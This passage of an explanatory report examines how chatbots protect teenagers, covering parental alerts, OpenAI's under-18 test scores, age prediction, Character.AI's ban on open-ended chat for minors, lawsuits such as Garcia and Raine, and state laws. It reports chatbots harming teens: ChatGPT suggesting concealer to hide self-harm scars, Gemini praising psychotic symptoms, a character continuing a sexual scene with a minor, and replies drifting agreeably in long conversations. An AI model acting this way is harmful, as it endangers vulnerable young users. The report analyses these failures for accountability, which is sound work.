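| Starting point | 10% | 50% | 80% | 40 |
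| Better detection | 10% | 90% | 80% | 72 |
| Every alerted parent responds in time | 10% | 50% | 100% | 50 |
| Half of families link | 50% | 50% | 80% | 200 |
| One family in 100 links | 1% | 50% | 80% | 4 |

The alerts can cover only teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. If 10% are linked, the alerts would miss 900 of every 1,000 teenagers, even if the software worked perfectly and every parent responded well. Fixing every fault that testers found in the alerts would therefore make no difference to most teenagers in crisis.

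The percentages can also affect one another. Parents who link their accounts may be more attentive, which would raise the share who respond. Teenagers with a linked parent may be more careful about what they type, which would lower the share that ChatGPT detects. The calculation counts only teenagers who tell ChatGPT about the crisis while signed in to their own account. If only 60% of teenagers in crisis did that, the 4% would fall to 2.4% of all teenagers in crisis.

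Common Sense Media suggests that OpenAI could require teenagers to have a linked parent before using ChatGPT, or find a way to notify someone when no parent is linked. A requirement would raise the share of teenagers with a linked parent more than any software improvement could. But it would also give teenagers a new reason to register as adults, and the testers who registered as adults stayed on the adult version for at least a week.

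How quickly an alert needs to reach a parent depends on the crisis. An eating disorder usually develops over months, so an alert that arrives the next day can still be very useful. A suicidal crisis can move much faster. In a 2009 study by Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues, nearly half of 82 patients in Austria who had survived a suicide attempt said they had first thought of suicide in that episode ten minutes or less before the attempt. Common Sense Media found that some mental-health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. OpenAI's current target is an hour. It may be able to get closer to 15 minutes, although it has far more users than those apps. For the fastest crises, even 15 minutes would be too long, and only ChatGPT's own reply could come soon enough.

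## What built-in safeguards achieve without a parent

ChatGPT's reply in such a crisis depends on work OpenAI did well beforehand. OpenAI provides no other protection for teenagers without a linked parent, who are probably the majority. Critics of parental controls want developers to do more of this work, but built-in safeguards also fail, and OpenAI's own tests show some of these failures.

### From written rules to a reply

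ChatGPT's safeguards for minors start with the Under-18 Principles, which OpenAI added in December 2025 to the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Under these principles, the model should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, encourage support from people offline, and neither talk down to teenagers nor treat them as adults. It should also take extra care with subjects such as self-harm and disordered eating, and when a teenager wants help keeping unsafe behaviour secret.

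The rules have no effect until developers train the model to follow them. OpenAI trains its models on additional safety data so that, for example, they refuse romantic role-play with teenagers and don't present themselves as a substitute for friends. Training makes a good reply more likely but can't guarantee one.

Classifiers add a second layer of protection. A classifier is a separate program that estimates how likely content is to belong to a category, such as sexual material involving a child. The company can then block or flag that content even if the main model missed the problem. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time.

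OpenAI works with ThroughLine to refer users in crisis to local helplines, so a teenager in Dublin shouldn't get an American number. During long sessions, reminders suggest taking a break. Both safeguards depend on the teenager to act. OpenAI's announcements don't give figures on how many teenagers call the helpline or close the app.

### OpenAI's under-18 scores

OpenAI published its first test results for under-18s in August 2026, in the system card *GPT-5.6* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the test cases and ran the tests. It took some of the hardest cases from real use, including attempts to trick the model, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary conversations. The table compares the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the June version of the model it replaced.

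| Category | June model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |

Failures on eating disorders fell by almost half, but the new model still failed about one in five hard cases. The score for emotional reliance worsened slightly, less than two weeks before OpenAI launched a teen version that it promised would discourage such reliance.

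The card also states that none of the differences from earlier models were statistically significant. By the usual statistical test, a rise from 63.5% to 80.8% would fall short of significance only if the category had fewer than about 50 test cases. The card doesn't give the number of cases, but either OpenAI tested very few conversations about eating disorders or the statement is wrong.

A model can also score well even if it sometimes fails to refer users to help. OpenAI mainly checks that a reply contains nothing its policies disallow, so a kind, harmless reply that never mentions a helpline might pass. This could explain why the model scored 98.7% on self-harm while Common Sense Media's testers, who counted referrals, found them in only 88% of the answers that needed one.

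The same card contains a worse result from simulated conversations with difficult users of all ages. The share of replies about self-harm that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway, because a trial with real users had shown no increase in bad replies, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The trial is the better guide to what most people experience, but conversations about suicide are a small part of real use, and the trial could miss a problem confined to the longest and most difficult of those conversations.

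OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol also improved on its predecessor in all six categories, and GPT-6 Luna improved in five. But an update can also make a chatbot less safe for every teenager who uses it, as the self-harm result from August suggests, and parents would have no way of knowing.

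### ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in November 2025

Outsiders had already found similar weaknesses. For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), researchers and Stanford psychiatrists posed as teenagers with 13 mental health conditions. They tested single messages and long conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually, using teen accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. Claude had no teen version because its maker, Anthropic, requires users to be adults.

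All four chatbots generally responded well to a plain statement such as "I'm thinking about killing myself", offering crisis lines and encouraging the user to talk to a trusted adult. They did much worse when a tester only hinted at the problem. When a tester wrote to ChatGPT about cutting, it gave two crisis lines. But in a longer conversation, a tester mentioned scratching as a way to cope and then asked for three pharmacy products to hide scars from the swim team, and ChatGPT recommended silicone sheets and a concealer.

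Meta AI correctly linked vomiting after meals to disordered eating, but dropped the idea as soon as the tester blamed an upset stomach. Gemini congratulated a tester with symptoms of psychosis on inventing a "crystal ball". Claude was better at connecting scattered signs and harder to distract, but it also initially treated symptoms of bulimia as a digestive problem.

The ChatGPT and Gemini accounts had parental controls or supervision turned on, so a child whose parents had set everything up could also have encountered these failures.

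The transcripts show that such failures happen, but not how often, and the testers didn't study what happened to real teenagers afterwards. The companies have since released newer models, but the weakness on eating disorders persisted. OpenAI's June 2026 model still failed more than a third of its hard cases on the subject.

When it released the results, Common Sense Media (2025) told companies to fix these problems or stop their chatbots from giving teenagers mental health support. The second option is hard to carry out because a chatbot that can't recognise a hidden eating disorder also can't tell that it should stop talking about food.

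TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) describes another test from November 2025, in which the Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teen account on ChatGPT and found risky content and delays before new settings took effect.

### Why long conversations are harder

A chatbot normally generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so Common Sense Media's explanation that chatbots process each message somewhat independently isn't quite right. The mention of scratching was probably still in the text when ChatGPT recommended the concealer. But the latest message was an everyday question with a routine answer, and the model gave the earlier clue too little weight.

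The chatbot's own replies also become part of the text it continues. After thirty friendly, agreeable answers, another agreeable one fits the pattern best, even if the chatbot should object to the thirty-first message. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 describes a test for this, in which OpenAI inserts bad replies from older models into very long conversations to see whether the new model continues in the same way.

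Training may add to the problem. Common Sense Media suspects that companies have trained their models heavily on obvious statements about suicide, which are easier to write and grade than hints spread over a month.

Conversation length would matter even if the model's replies never got worse as a conversation went on. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 10% in a conversation with 10 replies and 63% in one with 100 (1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* replies). A company that tests only single replies could truthfully report that 99% are safe, even though most of its heaviest users would eventually get a harmful one.

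One remedy is to have a separate system look for patterns. OpenAI says it can give GPT-6 Astra a "safety context" that combines warning signs from several conversations, and it reports significant gains on tests in which no single message reveals the danger. This method works only if the company keeps some record of earlier chats.

### When announced protections don't work

Instagram shows why outsiders need to check whether default protections work. In March 2025, Arturo Béjar, a whistleblower and former Meta employee, tried Instagram's safety features on test accounts for teenagers. According to Fairplay, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University worked with him to verify the results that summer. Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025) reported that 64% of the tools were ineffective and only 17% worked as Meta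 described.

The team tested 47 of 53 features, according to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*, so the 17% is eight features. About nine others reduced harm but had notable limitations. The remaining 30 or so include features that Meta had withdrawn as well as ones that failed. The 64% is therefore a fair measure of how many announcements still held true, but a less exact measure of how safe Instagram was. The count also weights trivial and vital features equally.

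*Meta's safety features fail teens, child safety groups find* reports that a filter against bullying didn't react to the phrases Meta had used in a press release to promote it. A feature that should have steered teenagers away from repeated self-harm content never appeared. Night-time muting of notifications did work, as did the requirement that a parent approve changes to settings.

Both of those follow a simple rule, while the failed features had to recognise what a message or post meant. Most chatbot safeguards also have to recognise meaning, which today's models do much better than a list of blocked words. Simple rules can fail too. ChatGPT's quiet hours failed when testers changed the time zone.

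Meta called the report "misleading" and "speculative", according to SA Observer. Fairplay and the other groups behind it campaign for stricter laws, so they had a reason to use strict criteria in their count. Meta's best response would be to publish its own test of each feature.

### What age errors cost

Even a perfect safeguard protects only the minors the company applies it to. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the signals its model uses include the age a user states, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. TechRepublic adds the general topics of conversation. Any of these signals can mislead the model. A teacher who prepares lessons for 13-year-olds may look like a pupil, while a child who mostly asks about programming late at night may look like an adult.

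If the model classifies a 13-year-old as an adult, the stricter content rules don't apply and her parents get no alerts, so the built-in and parental safeguards can fail together. An adult classified as a teenager loses access to some content until a selfie check restores it.

A company has to decide how sure it must be before it treats someone as an adult. If it considers leaving a child unprotected nine times as bad as inconveniencing an adult, it should use the teen version for anyone with more than a 10% chance of being under 18. In general, the cut-off is *a* / (*a* + *c*), where *a* is the harm of putting an adult in the teen version and *c* is the harm of putting a child in the adult version. About nine in ten people just above the 10% cut-off would be adults, so a company that is careful about children will inconvenience many adults.

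OpenAI says it uses the safer version when it isn't confident of a user's age, but it doesn't say how confident it has to be. The cut-off can't be very cautious for every kind of account, because testers who registered as 19 and then said they were 13 stayed in the adult version for a week. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* asks how parents or teenagers could contest a wrong classification. The selfie check helps only adults whom the model has mistaken for teenagers.

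Mistakes about a user's age matter more when the teen and adult versions differ more. Few adults will mind being placed in a teen version that is nearly as useful as the adult one, and few teenagers will lie to avoid it, but both groups have a strong reason to object or get around it if it lacks the main feature.

### Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat

Character.AI removed its main feature for teenagers. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, the company had previously offered parents Parental Insights, a tool that reported on a child's activity and time spent. Teenagers also had a version with restricted chat features. The reports could show a parent that a daughter spent her evenings with one character, but they didn't change what the character said to her.

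On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually reduce the limit, Fortune (2025) reported. Chief executive Karandeep Anand said chatbots were not the way to entertain teenagers. Minors could still make videos and images and reread their old chats. They also got Stories, in which the user chooses how a plot develops. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* presents it as an attempt to keep teenagers on the site. This format gives a character much less opportunity to become a user's confidant than open-ended chat does.

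The ban depends on identifying minors. Anand said Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom said they were under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. So fewer than two million users identified themselves as minors, and an unknown number of other minors had lied about their age.

To identify users under 18 for its ban on open-ended chats, Character.AI combined its own age model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that one clue was the type of character a user chose to chat with. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*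 (2025) noted questions about how the checks would work. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, an academic study published in April 2026, describes enforcement as weak and false ages as easy to enter. Its evidence that young people still get in is anecdotal and comes partly from their TikTok posts.

It is unclear where the others went. Some may have moved to ChatGPT, which has rules for minors, or to companion apps with hardly any, and others may have stopped using chatbots. Character.AI could partly answer this by publishing how many accounts it restricted, how many of those later passed an age check, and how many still use Stories.

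*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, reports that users described age restrictions as taking away a way of coping. Some accepted limits on sexual content but wanted to keep emotional and creative uses, and asked for time to adjust. That seems a reasonable request, particularly from a teenager who talks to a character every night. But the study also quotes a user whose chatbot continued a sexual scene after the user said they were underage. A company that can't reliably stop such scenes has a good reason to remove open-ended chat until it can.

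### What a developer can prevent and what takes a person

The developer and the people around a child can each do things that the other can't.

| Harm | What the developer can do | What a person nearby can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play with a chatbot | Train the model to refuse and block what gets through | Very little unless they find out |
| Instructions for self-harm | Refuse to give them | Lock away medicines and blades |
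| Growing dependence on a chatbot | Stop it from acting like a partner | Offer company and other things to do |
| An eating disorder that develops over months | Withhold diet tips and look for a pattern | Notice missed meals and arrange treatment |
| A suicidal crisis tonight | Reply at once with a helpline | Stay with the child and get them to a hospital |
| A child on an adult account | Estimate the user's age | Know it |

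Sexual role-play is the clearest case for developer responsibility, because the chatbot itself produces the harm and usually nobody else is there. Parents may not know which app to worry about. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in Reddit forums for teenagers and for parents. Among posts that named a platform, Character.AI appeared in 62% of those by teenagers but only 40% of those by parents. Only 62 posts by parents named a platform, and people who post about a problem aren't typical, but the gap is consistent with the surveys in which parents underestimated their children's use of chatbots.

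A developer can do least about trouble that began outside the chat. Even if a chatbot gives the best possible reply to a girl who has stopped eating, it can't weigh her or sit with her at dinner. Another person has to do that, though it need not be a parent, and for some teenagers it can't be. One young person quoted in *What Parents Can See* had no family to confide in and wrote that there was "nobody but me, my thoughts, and ChatGPT". Better parental controls wouldn't help someone in that position. A chatbot that names a helpline or suggests a school counsellor might be their only route to another person, so a missed referral is especially harmful for them.

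## Whether companies can point to parents in court

If a chatbot fails to refer a teenager to help and the teenager comes to harm, the family may sue. The company might tell the jury that the parents never set up the parental controls. If that argument lowers the damages, offering the controls reduces the company's liability even when they don't keep the child safe.

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot company can defend itself by pointing to parents. The two best-known cases concern boys who died before Character.AI or OpenAI offered parental controls, so neither company could say that the parents had ignored them. The defendants still brought parents into their arguments in other ways.

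### Negligence, defects and shared blame

Families usually bring some mix of the claims in this table.

| Claim | What the family has to show | How the company can point to parents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the child reasonable care and didn't take it, and this caused the harm | The parents' carelessness caused some or all of the harm |
| Defective design | The product was dangerous because of how the company designed it | The design was safe enough for families who used the controls |
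| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger, and a warning would have made a difference | The parents already knew, or would have ignored a warning |

Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. This rule covers products but generally not services or ideas, so a family has an easier case if the chatbot counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because it regarded the book's contents as ideas. A chatbot's bad advice resembles the contents of that book, but a missing age check is more like a missing safety feature on a physical product.

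Parental controls resemble optional safety equipment. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court held that a school bus wasn't defective just because the buyer had declined an optional back-up alarm. But the court limited this rule to buyers who know the product well and can weigh the risks themselves, and to products that are reasonably safe without the device in some normal uses. A bus company knows about buses, but many parents don't know that their child uses a chatbot, so a chatbot company would struggle to rely on this case unless it could show that a particular parent understood the danger.

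Comparative fault lets a jury divide blame by percentage. In California, a company generally has to pay all the economic losses it helped cause, such as medical bills, but only its own share of the damages for suffering. Suppose a jury sets a child's medical costs at $1 million and her suffering at $9 million, and assigns 80% of the blame to the company and 20% to her father. The company would pay all of the medical costs and $7.2 million for suffering, or $8.2 million in total, instead of the $10 million it would owe if the father bore no blame. The child could recover the remaining $1.8 million only by suing her father.

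When parents sue for their own loss after a child's death, a jury in many states can reduce their award if they were careless. The jury can also count the child's own carelessness, judged by the standard of a reasonable child of the same age.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The facts below are her allegations. Judge Anne Conway had to assume they were true when she ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the case (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025).

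Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, started using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from a fantasy series, and some of the conversations became romantic and sexual. Within months he was spending more time alone in his room and had quit the school basketball team. His parents noticed and took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about the chatbot and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with one of the characters, and died soon afterwards.

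Like J.F.'s parents in Texas, Sewell's parents had acted on what they saw without knowing that a chatbot might be the cause.

Conway rejected the defendants' argument that the failure-to-warn claim should be dismissed because Garcia hadn't alleged that she usually monitored or restricted her son's technology, used parental-restriction features or read the warnings that came with software. The argument has some logic, since a warning makes no difference to a parent who ignores warnings. But Conway knew of no authority that required a parent to plead such a history, and she found it enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers.

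But Conway noted that under Florida law, people who didn't read a product's warning, or who already knew the risks, can lose a failure-to-warn claim. At trial, the defendants could still have questioned Garcia about how she supervised her son. The ruling stopped them from using that issue to end the case before anyone had gathered evidence.

Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. Garcia had complained, for example, that it didn't confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This test is generous to families because almost any harmful reply to a child could count as a design defect. A proper age check, for instance, could have prevented every conversation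 Sewell had.

Conway also found that the company could owe Sewell a duty of care, even though it never had custody of him, as a hospital has of a patient. By releasing the app, the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. They therefore had to reduce the risk or make sure that someone took adequate precautions. A company could try to argue that parental controls are such a precaution, but it would have to explain why it expected parents to use them.

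The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment protected what the characters said. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She completely dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because any outrageous conduct had been directed at Sewell and not at his mother.

The case never reached a jury because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it, along with families' cases in other states, on confidential terms. The settlement doesn't show who was at fault. Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. The law professor Eric Goldman had suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope".

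### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after he died. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI's system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, while ChatGPT itself mentioned suicide 1,275 times. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They also asked the court to order age verification, parental consent and parental controls for minors.

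OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports. It also argued that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that any harm came at least partly from his misuse of the product. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes OpenAI as saying that its terms of use prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The terms also required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission.

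The helpline referrals are OpenAI's best defence, because they bear on whether ChatGPT caused the death and whether its design was reasonable. The Raines can reply that a product which refers a child to a helpline and then continues the dangerous conversation isn't safe.

The argument about misuse is much weaker. American courts generally excuse a manufacturer only for misuse that it couldn't foresee. OpenAI had built software to flag messages about self-harm, so it plainly expected some users to write them.

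The rule about parental permission has a similar problem because OpenAI didn't ask Adam's parents for permission or check that he had it, so they had no chance to refuse. Minors can also cancel most contracts, and Garcia relied on this in her response to Character.AI's terms. The Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe told senators that Character.AI had tried to hold her son to terms capping its liability at $100, which he had supposedly accepted at 15.

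OpenAI also came close to blaming the people around Adam when it pointed out in its answer that he had told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and was ignored. A teenager's statement to a chatbot is weak proof that this happened, but if a jury believed it, it could support an argument that others share the blame. In October 2025, the Raines had amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct. If they proved it, OpenAI probably couldn't reduce its share of the damages by pointing to anyone else's carelessness, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that intentional wrongdoers can't do so.

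The parental controls that OpenAI launched five months after Adam's death may help his parents' case. Most American courts don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, because that might discourage companies from making improvements. California makes an exception for strict liability, under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The Raines could therefore present the controls as evidence that OpenAI could have offered a safer design.

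No court has ruled on these defences yet, and there appears to be no trial date. A California court has grouped Raine with similar suits, in which most of the people harmed were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages in five of the deaths, and only Adam and a 17-year-old were minors. In July, lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced another suit over the death of a 15-year-old. If a child died after the controls became available, OpenAI could ask the court to decide whether an unused control counts against the parents, which can't be settled in Raine.

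### A Los Angeles jury hears about a family

Juries have already considered teenagers' home lives in cases about social media. In the first such trial in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and had become depressed. Meta's lawyers argued that her difficulties came from other sources, including conflict at home. The jurors also heard about Project MYST, in which Meta found little association between parental supervision and how well teenagers controlled their social media use.

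In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube. It added another $3 million to punish them. Both companies disputed the verdict.

The two shares add up to 100%, so the verdict put none of the blame on K.G.M.'s family. The jurors may still not have approved of how her parents supervised her. They may have thought that a company that designs an app for long use has more control over it than a parent does. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, and it concerned apps that many people use for hours a day, not private conversations with a chatbot.

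Both sides expect the family's behaviour to matter in later trials. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute over whether the next jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. This evidence can be relevant, because violence at home can cause depression on its own, but it can also turn jurors against a family. A child would then receive less compensation because her father was violent, even though she had less protection at home than other children and needed a safe product more.

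### New Mexico and the settlement with the states

A state that sues a company doesn't have to prove that a product injured a particular child, so the company has no individual parent to blame. In March 2026, a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta in New Mexico's lawsuit over children's safety on its platforms. The jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation.

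Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided the second part of the case without a jury. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that in August he compared Meta's platforms to factories and the harm to children to their pollution. The comparison leaves little room for an argument about parents, because a polluting factory usually can't escape a clean-up order by arguing that its neighbours could have protected themselves.

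Later that month, Meta settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general. The table compares the order with the settlement, using figures from Huamani and Schuettler, ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), and Ortutay, Chan and Huamani's *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*.

| | New Mexico order | Settlement with other states |
|---|---|---|
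| Legal status | A judge's ruling, which Meta said it would appeal | An agreement that needs a court's approval |
| Who benefits | Children in New Mexico | Children in 48 states |
| Money | $567 million, besides the jury's $375 million | Up to $18 billion over ten years |
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day by default |

Reports differ on the size of Meta's settlement. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives lower figures than The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026). According to the Journal, Meta will pay the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions.

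The 90 hours in New Mexico average three a day, but a teenager could use them all in nine ten-hour days. The settlement's daily limit is stricter, and only a parent can lift it. This gives parents more control, and the limit still protects the child if they never open the settings. ChatGPT's quiet hours, by contrast, are off until a parent turns them on.

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to provide warnings, restrict AI chatbots and improve age assurance. Meta must ask users for proof of age if it knows or estimates that they are under 13. Huamani and Schuettler point out that this is difficult because federal privacy law restricts the data a company can collect from children that young. The order sets no deadline for the measures.

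Neither outcome determines what happens when a family sues. Suits by individuals and school districts can continue under the settlement. Because Meta agreed to its terms, no judge had to decide whether the states were right.

### When a company advertises its controls

State attorneys general are now making similar arguments against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads only "Not so", in reply to an OpenAI page promoting its parental controls. The state accuses OpenAI of assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers when it isn't, and of collecting children's data with "no parental oversight". The last phrase is hard to defend literally, because parents had been able to link accounts for eight months. It would describe most families more fairly if few of them had linked accounts.

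Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, including to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that its guardrails are easy to get around, and they object to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. OpenAI may be able to show that its claims were accurate.

If the states succeed, advertising parental controls could increase a company's liability. A company that tells parents its alerts will reach them may have to show that the alerts do. American law can also hold someone liable for carelessly performing a voluntary protective service that others relied on. A mother who stopped checking on her son because she trusted the alerts might have a claim if one arrived three days late. This gives companies a reason to make alerts work or to stop offering them.

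### The incentives on each side

Holding companies liable can encourage them to exclude minors. Suppose a chatbot company earns $20 million a year from teenagers and expects to lose $30 million a year in lawsuits over harm to them. It would save $10 million a year by excluding teenagers, even if they get $100 million worth of help with schoolwork, because none of that value goes to the company. But if a $5 million safeguard prevents two-thirds of the harm, and the lawsuit losses fall in proportion, the company makes $5 million by keeping them. Liability therefore pushes companies towards exclusion mainly when they can't find an affordable safeguard that works.

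Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat after Garcia and other parents sued. The lawsuits probably contributed, although regulators and politicians were pressing the company too. Goldman fears that plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Lawsuits seem unlikely to destroy companies the size of OpenAI and Google, but a small developer might not survive one large verdict.

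Letting companies blame parents creates a different problem, because a company can then benefit when few parents use its tools. In an invented example, harm to children leads to $100 million in claims if no family links its accounts. Linking prevents one in ten cases among the families that do it, and juries cut damages by 20% when the parents hadn't linked. The company then pays $80 million if no family links and $90 million if every family does.

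| | 1% of families link | 50% of families link |
|---|---|---|
| Total claims | $99.9 million | $95 million |
| Reduction for parents who hadn't linked | $19.8 million | $10 million |
| What the company pays | $80.1 million | $85 million |

The company pays $4.9 million less when hardly anyone uses the tool, even though more children are harmed. Without the reduction, it would save the same amount by getting half of families to link. A company might still promote its controls out of concern for children or its reputation, but the legal rule would give it a financial reason not to.

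Ignoring everything a parent did would also be unfair. A father who receives an alert about his daughter, understands it and does nothing for a week bears some of the blame. Yet a rule that counts only what parents knew would make those who set up alerts easier to blame than those who never tried, because only the first group receives them. A cautious lawyer might then advise a family not to link their accounts.

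Many US states don't let a carmaker or another driver reduce an injured child's damages because the parents failed to use a car seat. Courts or legislatures could likewise stop chatbot companies from blaming parents in court for not linking their account to their child's, but still let a jury consider whether a parent ignored a clear and specific alert. The company would have to prove that the alert arrived in time for the parent to act.

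## How laws divide the duty between parents and companies

Legislatures can decide before a child is hurt who has to act, whereas courts usually divide blame afterward. Legislatures have taken five main approaches, and many laws use more than one.

| Approach | Who has to act | What it needs from parents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental consent | The company asks, then the parent decides | They read each request and understand the product | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), 1998 |
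| Duty to offer parental tools | The company builds them, then the parent uses them | They find the tools and keep using them | The family accounts in the CHATBOT Act |
| Safe defaults or risk assessments | The company | Nothing, though they may be able to loosen a default | California's SB 1119 |
| General duty of care | The company | Nothing | The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act |
| Ban for minors | The company | Nothing, and they can't make an exception | The GUARD Act |

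COPPA requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, but only if they aim at children or know that a user is that young. Many companies avoid this requirement by setting a minimum age of 13 and not checking it. Children then enter a false birthday, and the companies don't ask their parents for consent.

### California's first chatbot law and a veto

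California has tried several of these approaches in two years. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, the state's first law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), SB 243 requires operators, the companies that offer the chatbots, to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service. Operators must also say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human.

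Operators must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI. They must also take reasonable measures to keep their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

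SB 243 gives parents no controls or alerts. The closest provision is a required notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The law's main weakness is that its specific protections for minors apply only when a company knows a user is a minor, and a company that never checks ages knows this about few users.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed the stricter AB 1064. That bill would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), Newsom called such behaviour "abhorrent" but said the bill might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots at all. He wanted teenagers to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work on another bill.

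Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on industry pressure. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), a letter from technology trade groups, had asked Newsom to veto the bill and complained that its definitions were vague.

But Newsom's reading of the bill was reasonable. OpenAI's August 2026 model gave acceptable answers in 98.7% of the company's hard test cases on self-harm, so it was foreseeably capable of giving an unacceptable one. A company would have had to exclude minors or hope a court would read "foreseeably capable" narrowly.

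### What SB 1119 requires without a parent

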